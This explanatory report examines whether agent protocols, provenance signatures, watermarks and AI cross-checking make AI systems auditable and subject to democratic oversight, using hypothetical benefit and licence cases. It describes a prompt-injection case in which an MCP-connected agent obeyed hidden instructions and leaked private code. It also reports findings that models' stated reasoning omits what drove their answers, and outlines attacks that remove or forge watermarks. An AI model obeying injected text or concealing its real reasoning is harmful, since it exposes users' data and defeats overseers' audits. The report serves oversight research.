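# Can Interoperability Standards and Cross-Checking Between AI Systems Improve Auditability and Democratic Oversight?

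## What is claimed, and what would have to be true

Organisations increasingly use AI systems to make or prepare decisions out of view of the people affected. In response, researchers, companies and public bodies have proposed three technical measures: common protocols, so that systems from different makers exchange requests in a known format; signed records of where an output came from; and the use of one AI model to check another. The proposal is that together these measures would let outsiders examine AI systems, and that this would give the public control over them.

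This combines two claims: that the techniques let outsiders examine a system, and that examination leads to control. The first is mostly a question of engineering and statistics, but the second depends on institutions, and no protocol can settle it.

### Agents, logs, hashes and signatures

Most of the recent proposals concern AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, carries it out through other software, and uses the result to choose the next. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents delete files, send messages and issue payments. A mistake can therefore have effects in the world before anyone has read the output.

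A log is a list of entries that a system writes as it works, each recording a request, the reply and the time. Anyone who later wants to know what an agent did starts with the log. But a log is an ordinary file, and whoever holds it can usually edit it.

Cryptography offers two ways to make edits to a log visible. One is a hash chain, in which each log entry contains a cryptographic hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one digit in the file produces a very different string, and the formula is designed to make it impractical to find a second file with the same string. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

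A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. The signer uses the key to compute a code from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code was made with the secret key and that the file has not changed since. The check covers only origin and alteration, so a false statement can have a valid signature.

### What each mechanism could show

An interoperability standard is a published format or protocol that lets systems built by different organisations exchange data or requests. One current example for agents is the Model Context Protocol, which gives AI applications a standard way to reach tools and data. The *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, compares such protocols to a USB-C connector because they let an agent book trains and hotels from dozens of providers without a custom-built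 link to each. They could also let an auditor read the traffic of many systems with one tool. A protocol could help show which system requested what from which other system, and what came back.

A provenance record shows where an output came from and how it was changed. The best-known standard, C2PA, covers images and other media files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes something similar for agents: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that a website can tell it from an impostor.

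Cross-verification means using one AI model to check the output of another, or comparing the answers of several. It is the only one of the three mechanisms that aims to test whether an output is correct. Correctness is judged against ground truth, the answer someone has established independently of the models being checked. Cross-verification is attractive because ground truth is often expensive or slow to get, while a second model is cheap to run. But models can share errors, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

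### Auditability does not entail democratic oversight

From here on, auditability means the degree to which someone outside the organization that runs a system can establish what the system did and test whether that was right. It does not require understanding the system's inner workings. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) makes the same distinction, noting that an auditor can compare decisions with a predefined standard even if the model that made them is neither transparent nor explainable.

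The words "outside the operator" matter because common usage is looser. The NTIA's *Glossary of Terms*, an official US text, says organisations can audit their own systems. The Singapore document says an agent's actions should remain reconstructible "by authorised parties" but doesn't specify who authorises them, so a system that only the operator's chosen contractor could inspect might qualify. A policy paper from the German Marshall Fund, *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, found that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning and may refer to a self-assessment or to a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data.

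Democratic oversight is the ability of citizens, through legislatures, courts, regulators, the press or direct access, to learn what AI systems do and to change it. It also involves accountability, which the political scientist Mark Bovens defines in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without possible consequences, Bovens calls this only "non-committal provision of information". Bovens considers transparency an important prerequisite for accountability but not enough by itself, since information can be public without any particular forum scrutinising it.

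A system can be highly auditable and still escape democratic oversight in at least two ways. The outside auditor may represent only itself. For example, a bank that audits its supplier's agent under contract may see everything without the public seeing any of it. Or an outside auditor may establish exactly what a system did but have no means of changing it. Democratic oversight is also possible without auditability, since a parliament can ban a system that it has never been able to inspect.

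*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, observes that social scientists use "accountability" for an ordinary person's ability to hold an institution responsible, while engineers use it for a system's capacity to trace, justify and assign responsibility for its decisions. An engineering paper can therefore achieve full traceability and call it accountability, and a reader may wrongly conclude that ordinary people can now hold the institution responsible.

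### Five conditions

For technical records to give the public control over what an AI system does, five things have to be true together:

1. Record: a record exists of what the system did, with enough detail to reconstruct it.
2. Integrity: the record is intact, so nobody has altered it since.
3. Access: an outsider may read it.
4. Testing: the outsider can test it against ground truth.
5. Power: someone has the power to act on the result.

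The claim requires all five conditions to hold together. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in about one case in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The figures are arbitrary and the conditions are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows why perfecting one condition may achieve little. For example, stronger signatures on a log don't help outsiders who can never read it.

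In a hypothetical case, a woman earns €900 a month, but her employer falls behind and pays her wages for January, February and March together in March, €2,700 in all. She applies for housing benefit, which is open to people earning under €1,500 a month. Under the regulation, wages count toward the month in which they were earned. The welfare office's AI agent requests her earnings from the tax authority through a shared protocol and receives a signed reply showing the March payment. It treats the €2,700 as her monthly income and drafts a refusal. A second model, from a different company, confirms that 2,700 is more than 1,500 and passes the draft, and an official sends the letter.

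All three mechanisms were in use, and the decision is wrong. Whether anyone can put it right depends on the five links.

A log might contain the line "income check failed" but no figure. Nian and colleagues describe this gap in a log that mentions a database call but includes neither the query nor the data returned. They also prove that if a rule depends on some field, and every relevant entry lacks that field, nobody can decide from the log whether the system obeyed the rule, however many other events the log contains. The gap is common in practice. *Right to History* (2026) examined several widely used agent frameworks and found none that produced a lasting, independently verifiable record of actions. European law will require automatic logging for high-risk systems, among which Verma and colleagues count social welfare systems. For such uses, the duty applies only from 2 December 2027,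 as Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, and the article that imposes it does not specify which records would settle a given dispute.

Suppose instead that the figure was in the log, and that the office's contractor deleted the entry after the woman complained. A hash chain exposes the deletion only if some other body holds a copy of a recent hash; otherwise the contractor can recompute the whole chain. Even then, the chain protects only what the contractor wrote down. In an example Zhao constructs, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway's own log lists four. Zhao proves that no sound method can confirm that every action complied from records that only the audited party writes, because the same records would also fit a history with one more, unlogged violation.

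An experiment that Zhao cites supports the same conclusion. Researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. For the woman's claim, the tax authority's record of the request could serve as the outside log.

Even if all the conditions so far are met, access can still fail. The full record is on the contractor's servers, and when the woman's adviser asks the office for it, the office says it has no copy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* explains that US freedom-of-information law does not directly apply to the private vendors that supply such systems. Often an outsider could not even learn that an AI system was involved. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries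 require governments to disclose the AI systems they use, the lowest result of any indicator in the index.

Suppose the adviser now has the complete, intact log. Every check succeeds. The tax authority's signature is valid, €2,700 is the figure it sent, and the draft matches the letter. The cryptography confirms that the number was transmitted faithfully, but the agent then misread it. The adviser can find the error only with the payslips and the text of the regulation, which are the ground truth here. The second model's approval doesn't help, because that model saw the same figure and checked the arithmetic. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) acknowledges a related limit in its own design for public funding decisions. A cryptographic audit trail supports challenges to a decision, but it does not ensure non-discrimination or competent human review.

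The last condition is the power to correct what has gone wrong. The adviser may prove the mistake after the deadline for appeals has passed. Or a tribunal may correct the woman's file but have no authority over how the agent reads late wages, so the next claimant with a struggling employer gets the same letter. Whoever finds the fault need not have the power to correct it, but they need a way to get someone who does to act. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen, who can expose mismanagement but usually cannot enforce a remedy, and who rely on parliament to put pressure on a minister.

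The chain would be too strict without two qualifications. First, the law can make a missing record count against the operator. If tribunals annulled every refusal that an office could not document, the woman would win without a log. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information. Second, one authenticated violation is enough to disprove the claim that an agent always followed its policy, while confirming the claim requires evidence about every action. Partial records are therefore more useful to someone contesting a single decision than to a legislature that wants to know whether the system works.

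### The hopeful and the sceptical positions

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want agents to carry identifiers that a registry can trace to a legally responsible person, and they think existing protocols and "durable records of agent activity" are enough to start without new legislation. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that every agent action should trace back to a real person who can withdraw the agent's authority. The writer David Brin (2026) makes the broadest case for cross-verification. He argues that societies have restrained powerful humans through competition between lawyers, businesses and scientists, and that AI systems could hold each other accountable in the same way. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that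 while earlier technologies made the state more capable and more opaque, AI might make it more capable and easier for courts, legislatures and the public to scrutinise.

Sceptics mostly accept that better records are possible but doubt that they lead to better oversight. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, distinguishes "soft" accountability, where an institution has to give answers, from "hard" accountability, where it also faces consequences. Fox argues that exposure works through shame, so it may not affect the shameless.

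The two camps mostly address different links. Hadfield and colleagues aim to make agents answerable to existing legal and financial systems, which assumes that those systems will act. That is a fair assumption in Shikiar's setting, because a merchant or bank that distrusts an agent can refuse the transaction, but a benefit claimant has no such leverage over a welfare office. Brin's analogy has a similar gap. Opposing lawyers have clients with opposed interests and a judge to decide between them, while the model that checked the refusal had no stake in finding a mistake. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) tries to fill part of these gaps with an audit procedure that maps who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party, including AI auditors. The procedure also requires a named human with authority to withhold the final opinion.

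The sceptical case also has a weakness, because much of it predates AI agents and concerns government transparency in general. In *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, Fung and Kosack reviewed transparency initiatives around the world that aimed at accountability and found mixed results that varied by political setting.

Different links require different kinds of evidence. Technical specifications show what systems must record and how they protect it. Field tests of deployed systems provide evidence about integrity and access by showing whether provenance records survive ordinary handling and reach the people who are supposed to see them. Probability theory and controlled experiments apply to testing, because they can show how far a second model can substitute for ground truth. Older technologies offer precedents for two of the links. Engineers have tried using independently written software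 to check for errors, and public logs of website certificates to keep records intact and open. Access and power depend mainly on law and on how institutions behave, so laboratory experiments on AI models provide almost no evidence about them.

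## What the agent protocols record, and what they leave out

Two protocols for AI agents are in wide use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data. Its current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the announcement of that version reports that developers download the main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another, even one built by a different company. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes version 1.0 as the protocol's first stable specification.

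Both specifications use capitalised keywords with fixed meanings. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation that developers can ignore with good reason, and MAY an option. The difference matters to auditors because a field that developers may leave out will be missing from some logs.

An invented case shows what each protocol records. A man applies to a city for a licence to run a market stall. The city refuses licences to anyone with an unpaid fine for a trading offence. The city's agent sends the man's name and date of birth to a contractor's agent and asks it to check for unpaid fines. The contractor's agent searches a court's records server by name alone, and the server returns two people, one born in 1961 who owes €340 and one born in 1987 who owes nothing. The applicant was born in 1987, but the contractor's agent reports an unpaid fine of €340 and the city refuses the licence.

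### From the city to the contractor: A2A

The city's agent starts by reading the contractor's agent card, a file that describes the contractor's agent and gives its address. The card has had a standard location on the agent's website since a 2025 revision, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to state the agent's name, version, capabilities and skills. The name of the organisation that provides the agent and a digital signature are optional.

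Next, the city's agent sends a message, which must contain an identifier, the sender's role (client or agent) and some content, here the name, date of birth and request. The contractor's agent can respond by opening a task, which has a unique identifier and can be looked up later. For simple requests, it can instead reply with a single message, in which case there is no task record to consult.

Suppose it opens a task. The task has a state, such as "submitted", "working" or "completed", and can pause while the agent waits for more input or authorisation. The state is a required field, but the time the agent entered it is optional. When the work is done, the agent returns an artifact, A2A's term for an output such as a document or a set of data. Here the artifact contains one line about a €340 fine.

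The task's history may not show an auditor how the agent reached its result, because the history field is optional and the contractor's agent decides which messages to keep in it. The specification warns clients not to rely on messages for critical information. It also allows for operators purging tasks after completion.

Even a full history would leave out the search at the court. A2A's designers wanted agents from rival firms to cooperate without exposing their "internal state, memory, or tools". According to the Agentic AI Foundation guide, the client receives a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but nothing about the other agent's model or plan. This makes commercial sense, since few firms would join a protocol that published their methods. But it leaves the auditor with an A2A record that omits the step where the mistake happened.

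Under the A2A Protocol specification, a server must not reveal a task's existence to anyone without permission to see it, and its error message should not distinguish a missing task from a forbidden one. This protects the applicant from snooping, but it also prevents a journalist or ombudsman without credentials from finding out whether there is a record to request.

An optional feature lets a client register a web address to which the agent sends updates on a task, and the agent must try to deliver each update at least once. The feature is meant to help clients follow long jobs, but a city could register its auditor's address. The auditor would then have its own copy of the states and artifacts, which neither the city nor the contractor could edit. This would work only if the contractor's agent supports the feature and the city wants the auditor to monitor the task.

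### From the contractor to the records server: MCP

The second half of the case is an MCP exchange between the contractor's agent, which is the client, and the court's records server.

Until July 2026, the client and server opened a connection with a handshake, and requests sent over the web could carry a session identifier that grouped them. The current version removes both, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Every request now includes the protocol version and the features the client supports. A client can still ask a server to describe itself first, but it doesn't have to. The maintainers made the change so that any copy of a server can answer any request, which makes large services easier to run.

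The change makes a single logged request easier for auditors to interpret, because the request no longer depends on what the two sides agreed earlier. But auditors can no longer use a session number from the protocol to tell which requests belonged together.

The client then asks for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description and a schema, which defines the inputs the tool accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets the list change over time and vary with the caller's permissions, so an auditor needs the list as it stood at the time. If the court's schema made the date of birth optional, a search by name alone was a valid request, and whoever designed the tool may be partly to blame.

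To use a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments, in this case a search for fines with the applicant's name. Each request has an identifier, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires it to be unique only among the sender's unanswered requests, so "Request 2" could recur many times in a day. The basic message format has no field for a signature or the time, so the time in a log comes from the clock of whoever wrote the log.

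Without a signature, neither party can prove what the other sent if they later disagree. Encryption can protect a message in transit, but it doesn't provide that proof. If the court's log has two records and the contractor's has one, the auditor can tell that one log is wrong but can't tell which from the messages alone.

In the current version, requests over the web must now repeat the method and the tool's name in a header, which intermediaries can read without opening the body of the request. A gateway between the two organisations can therefore log every tool call. This log is kept outside the agent's own software, like the one that proved reliable in the experiment Zhao cites.

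The result contains the two court records, a marker that the request is complete, and possibly an error flag. Servers can also pause a call to request more input, such as a user's confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. An auditor could look for that answer to check whether anyone approved an action, although it proves only that the client's software reported an approval. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call.

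Log-keeping is also only a recommendation. The last item in a list of security advice is that clients should "log tool usage for audit purposes". The specification doesn't specify in that item which details to log or how long to keep the logs.

Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) describes a separate MCP feature through which servers send log messages to clients. The July version of MCP deprecates the feature, so it still works but new software should not adopt it. Auditors lose little, because it is mainly a debugging aid. Servers can send messages only when the client requests them, and the messages must not contain personal information, so they could not have identified the stall-holder. The maintainers direct developers to OpenTelemetry instead.

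### Joining the logs of different companies

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for records of what software does. Its central idea is the trace, a set of linked log entries for one task as it passes through several systems. To link the entries, each system passes on a short code in the World Wide Web Consortium's standard Trace Context format. An example in the Model Context Protocol specification is `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`.

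The first two digits give the format version. The next 32 characters identify the whole trace, and the 16 after that identify the step that sent the request. The last two digits indicate whether the sender may have recorded that step.

In the licence case, the city's software would generate the 32 characters when its agent starts on the application, and send them to the contractor with the number of its own step. The contractor's software would keep the 32 characters, record the city's step as the parent of its own, and generate a new step number to send to the court. The court's server would do the same. An auditor with all three logs could then search for the 32 characters and use the parent numbers to put the steps in order, without any company needing to see another's log.

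The trace fields in MCP are optional. A2A's task and message formats have no trace field, so the trace code normally travels in the header of the web request. Some A2A software now handles this for the developer. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Alpha2 Released* announces built-in OpenTelemetry support in the Java kit.

Engineers built tracing to find slow or broken software, which limits its use as evidence. Trace Context allows a system at the edge of a secure network to discard the incoming trace identifier and start a new trace, as a defence against hostile traffic. The link is therefore most likely to break where responsibility passes from one organisation to another. Operators of busy systems also often keep only a sample of their traces. Keeping one in a hundred is fine for measuring delays, but it will usually miss the case that somebody is contesting.

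OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI define standard names for the operation (such as a call to a model or the use of a tool), the model involved and the amount of text processed. They also define fields for prompts, tool arguments and tool results, but the operator has to switch on recording for these because they may be large or sensitive. With the default settings, the contractor's trace could show that its agent called the fines tool and that the call succeeded in 0.4 seconds. It would not show the name searched or the two records returned, which is the same gap that Nian and colleagues describe in database logs.

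### Who is behind the agent

An auditor usually needs to know who is answerable for a system, but even a complete trace identifies only the system. MCP lets clients and servers state their names in each message, but the Model Context Protocol specification says that nobody verifies these names and that developers should not rely on them for security. Login credentials are better evidence, because if the court's server requires them, its log will show which account made the search.

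That account probably belongs to the contractor. If the contractor uses one account for all its customers, the court's log won't show which city asked or include any official's name. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a remedy that builds on existing web login standards. The agent would present credentials that identify the user and the agent, and a delegation token that states what the user has allowed the agent to do. In the licence case, the court could receive proof that the city's licensing office had authorised this agent to look up one applicant's fines until midnight.

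In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on the same problem, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, limit what they may do, and link their actions to a human's authorisation in tamper-resistant records. The paper was a non-binding consultation, but its questions cover what the court's log leaves out.

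Researchers have proposed broader schemes. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier with information attached, such as the system's record of incidents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) combines agent identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs. Both identifiers and logs are needed to establish who ran an agent and what it did. The registry that Hadfield and colleagues want would also identify a legally responsible person.

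None of these schemes establishes who is to blame. Even with perfect identifiers, the city could truthfully say that it had passed on the right date of birth, the contractor that the court's tool accepted searches by name, and the court that it had returned both records correctly. But the applicant would know from the identifiers whom to complain to and which logs to ask for.

### What an auditor could establish

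Suppose all three organisations kept their messages in full. Their logs would overlap without being identical.

| Party | What its log holds | What its log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| City | The contractor's card, the message with the applicant's name and 1987 birth date, the task's identifier and states, the artifact reporting a €340 fine | The search at the court and its result |
| Contractor | The city's message, the court's list of tools, the search by name alone, both court records, the artifact | What the city did with the artifact |
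| Court | The contractor's account, the search by name alone, both records it returned | The applicant's birth date, the city's role, the purpose of the search |

An auditor could not find the mistake in the city's log alone, where the artifact looks like an ordinary answer, or in the court's log, which records an ordinary search. Only the contractor's log contains the whole mistake, and the contractor has the most to lose by handing it over.

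But the auditor may not need it. The city's log shows a birth date going into the contractor's system, and the court's log shows that the search came out without one and that the record for the man born in 1987 was clean. Together, these logs locate the fault without the contractor's help. This is the best argument that interoperability brings auditability. Every message between organisations has a sender and a receiver, and if both keep a copy, a party in the middle can't easily rewrite what it received or sent.

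An auditor would probably ask at least five questions about the refusal:

1. What did each party send and receive?
2. Do the entries in the three logs belong to the same application?
3. Who is responsible for the contractor's agent?
4. Did the contractor's agent do anything else with the applicant's data?
5. Why did it leave out the date of birth?

The answers depend on whether the parties used the optional features. The middle column below shows the answers if they kept every message but filled in only what the protocols require. The right-hand column shows the answers if they also used the optional fields, passed on the trace code and logged in with credentials.

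| Question | Required fields only | Optional features as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What each party sent and received | Yes | Yes, with more reliable times |
| 2. Whether the entries belong together | Only by matching names and approximate times | Yes, unless a party restarted the trace |
| 3. Who is responsible | A web address and an unverified name | The firm, and the authorising official if a delegation token was used |
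| 4. Whether the agent did anything else | No | No |
| 5. Why it left out the date of birth | No | No |

Better fields wouldn't let an auditor answer the fourth question. If the contractor's agent also sent the applicant's details to a marketing database, the exchange would appear in the database's log and perhaps in the contractor's, but the city and the court would have no record of it. Zhao's proof about records that only the audited party writes applies here. An auditor could learn more if all of the contractor's traffic had to pass through a gateway that someone else ran.

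### Whether a common format is enough

The first two answers in the table are gains. Without shared protocols, the auditor would have to learn a different message format for each pair of organisations before comparing anything. With them, one program could check thousands of licence decisions for birth dates that appear in the input but not in the output. That would show whether the stall-holder was unlucky or the contractor's agent regularly drops birth dates, which is what a city council should care about.

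All of this assumes that the parties kept their messages and will show them to the auditor. A protocol governs what travels between systems, but each recipient decides what happens to a message afterwards, unless a contract or law restricts that choice. The city could require the contractor to keep logs as a condition of its contract, but it has no contract with the court, and the applicant has no contract with any of them except perhaps the city.

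The effect on auditing also depends on what the city would have done without shared protocols. If it would have used a contractor and a court database anyway, shared protocols make the arrangement easier to audit than custom-built links would. But easy connections may also lead cities to delegate work they used to do themselves. A licensing office that once searched the court's records directly had the whole case in one file. After delegation, the case is spread across three logs, one of which belongs to a firm whose methods the protocol is designed to keep private. There seems to be no evidence yet on which effect is larger.

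The last question, why the agent left out the date of birth, is the hardest, because a trace shows what was sent but not why. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the contractor might have kept that text. It could contain a useful lead, such as a line saying that the name looked unusual enough to identify one person, but it is weak evidence of what caused the output. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested models on questions that came with a hint at the answer. In the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but the result shows that written reasoning can leave out what determined an answer. An auditor would learn more by running the same agent on the same message a few hundred times, with and without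 small changes, to see when it drops the date. That requires access to the system or an exact copy of it, as well as the log.

### The Interoperable Context letter

Industry support for more open formats grew in December 2026, but with a different aim. Interoperable Context (2026), an open letter dated 7 December, commits its listed collaborators, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion, to expanding support for standards that let customers move their "context" from one AI product to another. Examples of context include knowledge bases, plugins, skills (reusable instructions for a kind of task), and documents that one agent creates and another can use. The letter names MCP as one of the foundational standards.

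According to the letter, however, users and platforms may reasonably expect conversation histories, memories and "other internal states" to stay private within an agent or its host platform, and providers may need to protect information about their models and systems.

If the contractor in the licence case had written a skill with the instruction "search for fines by name", the letter's approach would make that file easy to move and to read. This would help an auditor, since one bad instruction could explain many wrong refusals. But the history of what the agent did with a particular applicant may stay behind. A city that changed suppliers could keep its instructions but lose its record of past decisions, unless its contract prevented this.

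The letter is about customer choice and does not mention audits, so it would be unfair to read it as a refusal of oversight. Conversation histories are also some of the most sensitive data that AI companies hold, and a format for exporting them would mainly serve the customer, who may be the organisation an outsider wants to examine. Still, the letter shows that companies can agree on interoperability while leaving out most of what an auditor needs to reconstruct a decision.

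### Security and privacy costs

Connecting more systems gives attackers more ways in. The best-known danger for agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text an agent will read. In May 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated it on an agent connected through MCP to GitHub, a service where programmers store code. An attacker posted a message in a public project. When the agent read the message, it followed the hidden instructions, fetched data from the user's private projects and published it. The damage came from giving one agent access to both text from strangers and private data, even though each connection worked as intended.

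The licence case has the same structure. An applicant could write instructions in a free-text field on the form, and the city's agent would pass the text to the contractor's agent, which can search court records.

The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit how often clients call their tools. Clients should ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them what will be sent. Clients must also treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server. The July version tightened the login rules to stop clients reusing credentials from one authorisation service with another. These measures reduce the risk, but the confirmation step is only a recommendation, and an official who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. With a shared protocol, a single correction to a common software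 kit can protect everyone who installs it, but a flaw in the kit exposes all its users until they update.

Fuller logs increase the privacy risk, as the licence case shows. If everyone keeps every message, the applicant's details are stored in three places. So is part of the record of a man born in 1961 who hadn't applied for anything. His unpaid fine is now in a private contractor's files and in the city's, where it isn't linked to the right person. Someone could steal or misuse each additional copy. Chan, Ezell and colleagues, who favour activity logs, discuss the same concern and add that such logs could concentrate power in whoever holds them.

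One way to keep less in each log is for the contractor to store only a hash of the court's answer, while the court keeps the answer itself. An auditor with the right to see the court's copy could recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. The hashed text must include a long random string, because otherwise anyone with the hash could find a date of birth by hashing all of the about 36,500 dates in a century, which takes well under a second, and seeing which one matches. The method fails if the court deletes its copy.

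Another reply is to delete logs after a fixed period and restrict who can open them. This protects the privacy of people whose cases nobody disputes, which is most of them. But the period has to be longer than the time people have to appeal. If the contractor deletes its logs after 30 days and the applicant has three months to contest the refusal, the evidence he needs may be gone before he appeals. A city could avoid that by keeping the records of any refused application until the appeal deadline has passed, but it would then hold more data about people it has turned down than about those it has approved.

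## How provenance records work and how they can be defeated

The logs in the licence case stay with the organisations that wrote them, whereas a C2PA provenance record is normally stored inside the file it describes. Anyone who receives the file can therefore inspect the record without asking for access to a server. But this is useful only if the record is still intact when the file arrives and the recipient knows what a successful check proves.

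C2PA is the name of both a standard and the industry coalition behind it, which includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The coalition had more than 500 members in July 2026, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

### From the image generator to the viewer

In a hypothetical case, a charity asks an AI image tool for a picture of a flooded high street to illustrate a fundraising appeal. Along with the picture, the tool builds a manifest, a signed bundle of provenance statements that the C2PA specification (2026) calls assertions. The tool lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with a secret key.

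For a new AI image, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) calls for a record of at least the action ("created"), the time, the name of the software, and a code for the type of source. The code for a picture made entirely by a model is `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. The software can also record the model's name, the prompt, and how far a human guided the model.

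One assertion contains a hash of the file, which C2PA calls a hard binding. The signature also covers this hash, so nobody can alter the picture and replace the hash unnoticed.

The charity's designer then opens the picture in an editor and uses an AI tool to remove a parked car. The editor adds a second manifest, with a new hash because the pixels have changed. This manifest lists the action "opened", which points to the earlier version, and then "edited". It can also give the coordinates of the rectangle where the car was. The original manifest stays in the file as history, but its hash no longer matches the picture.

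A reader of the appeal downloads the picture and opens it in a validator, a program that checks manifests. The validator checks:

1. The signature: does it fit the claim and the signer's public key?
2. The certificate: has a recognised authority confirmed who holds that key? C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it recognises.
3. The hash: does the file still produce the hash in the newest manifest?

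If all three checks succeed, the reader knows who signed the statements and that the file has not changed since, apart from any parts the signer left out of the hash. The signer is normally the company that made the software, as Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains, so in this case the certificate would identify neither the charity nor the designer.

As with any signature, the signed statements can still be false, and the picture may not show what its caption claims. A photographer could stage a rescue and photograph it with a C2PA camera, and every check would succeed. C2PA deliberately set this limit. By principle, its specifications should assess only whether provenance data is well formed, belongs to the file and is free from tampering, and should not judge whether the data is "good" or "bad".

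### Flaws in the checks themselves

Even the narrower guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, examined the specification, several validators and the programme that certifies C2PA products. They built forgeries and used formal methods, which analyse a protocol mathematically to find sequences of steps that violate its guarantees.

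The most serious flaw concerns stolen or misused keys. An issuer can revoke the certificate for such a key, but C2PA doesn't require validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked. The photographer Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one Adobe validator still reported the signature as valid and another company's validator reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

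Dates in provenance records are also weak evidence. An independent service can add a timestamp to show when a signature existed, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can therefore replace the timestamp without detection. For example, a valid picture of last year's flood could appear with this week's date.

The hash may not cover the whole file either. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left location data outside the hash, and the researchers inserted a false location that a validator then displayed.

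Provenance records can also stop working without an attack. In a C2PA pilot, Arizona's Secretary of State published an image that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. By comparison, US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

Most of these flaws look repairable. Golaszewski and colleagues report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, although version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet. Their forgeries show that these attacks work, but not how often anyone uses them.

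### What survives a screenshot

The easiest way to defeat a manifest is to remove it. C2PA offers no protection against complete removal, which often happens by accident. A screenshot is a new file with no manifest. Re-encoding and most upload paths also strip manifests, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Because signing is voluntary, a viewer can conclude almost nothing from a missing manifest.

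One of engineers' two backups is an invisible watermark, a pattern of small changes to the pixels that people don't notice but a detector can read. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version, SynthID, in which one neural network adds the pattern to a finished picture and another looks for it. Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way by October 2025. A watermark can also carry a short identifier that leads to a stored copy of the manifest.

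Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, measured how well a different watermark, Meta's Pixel Seal, survives ordinary handling. They put a 256-bit message into each of 500 AI images. A detector reading an unmarked image gets about half the bits right by chance, so they counted the watermark as present if at least 75% were right. The lowest share of bits recovered from any image was 97.3% after compression, 90.2% after a 10% crop and 90.6% after a simulated screenshot, so the detector found the watermark in every image. The changes were mild and the watermark was strong, and the researchers caution that weaker watermarks might fail.

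Watermarks can also be removed deliberately. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that deliberate attacks defeated SynthID in a test on 20 images. Attackers may also be able to copy a watermark onto images that shouldn't carry it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes an audit of one family of watermarks, which found that a single marked image could be enough to remove or imitate the mark without the secret key.

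If the detector is public, anyone can audit its results, but an attacker can also keep adjusting a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark. If only selected people can use it, the public has to take their word for the result.

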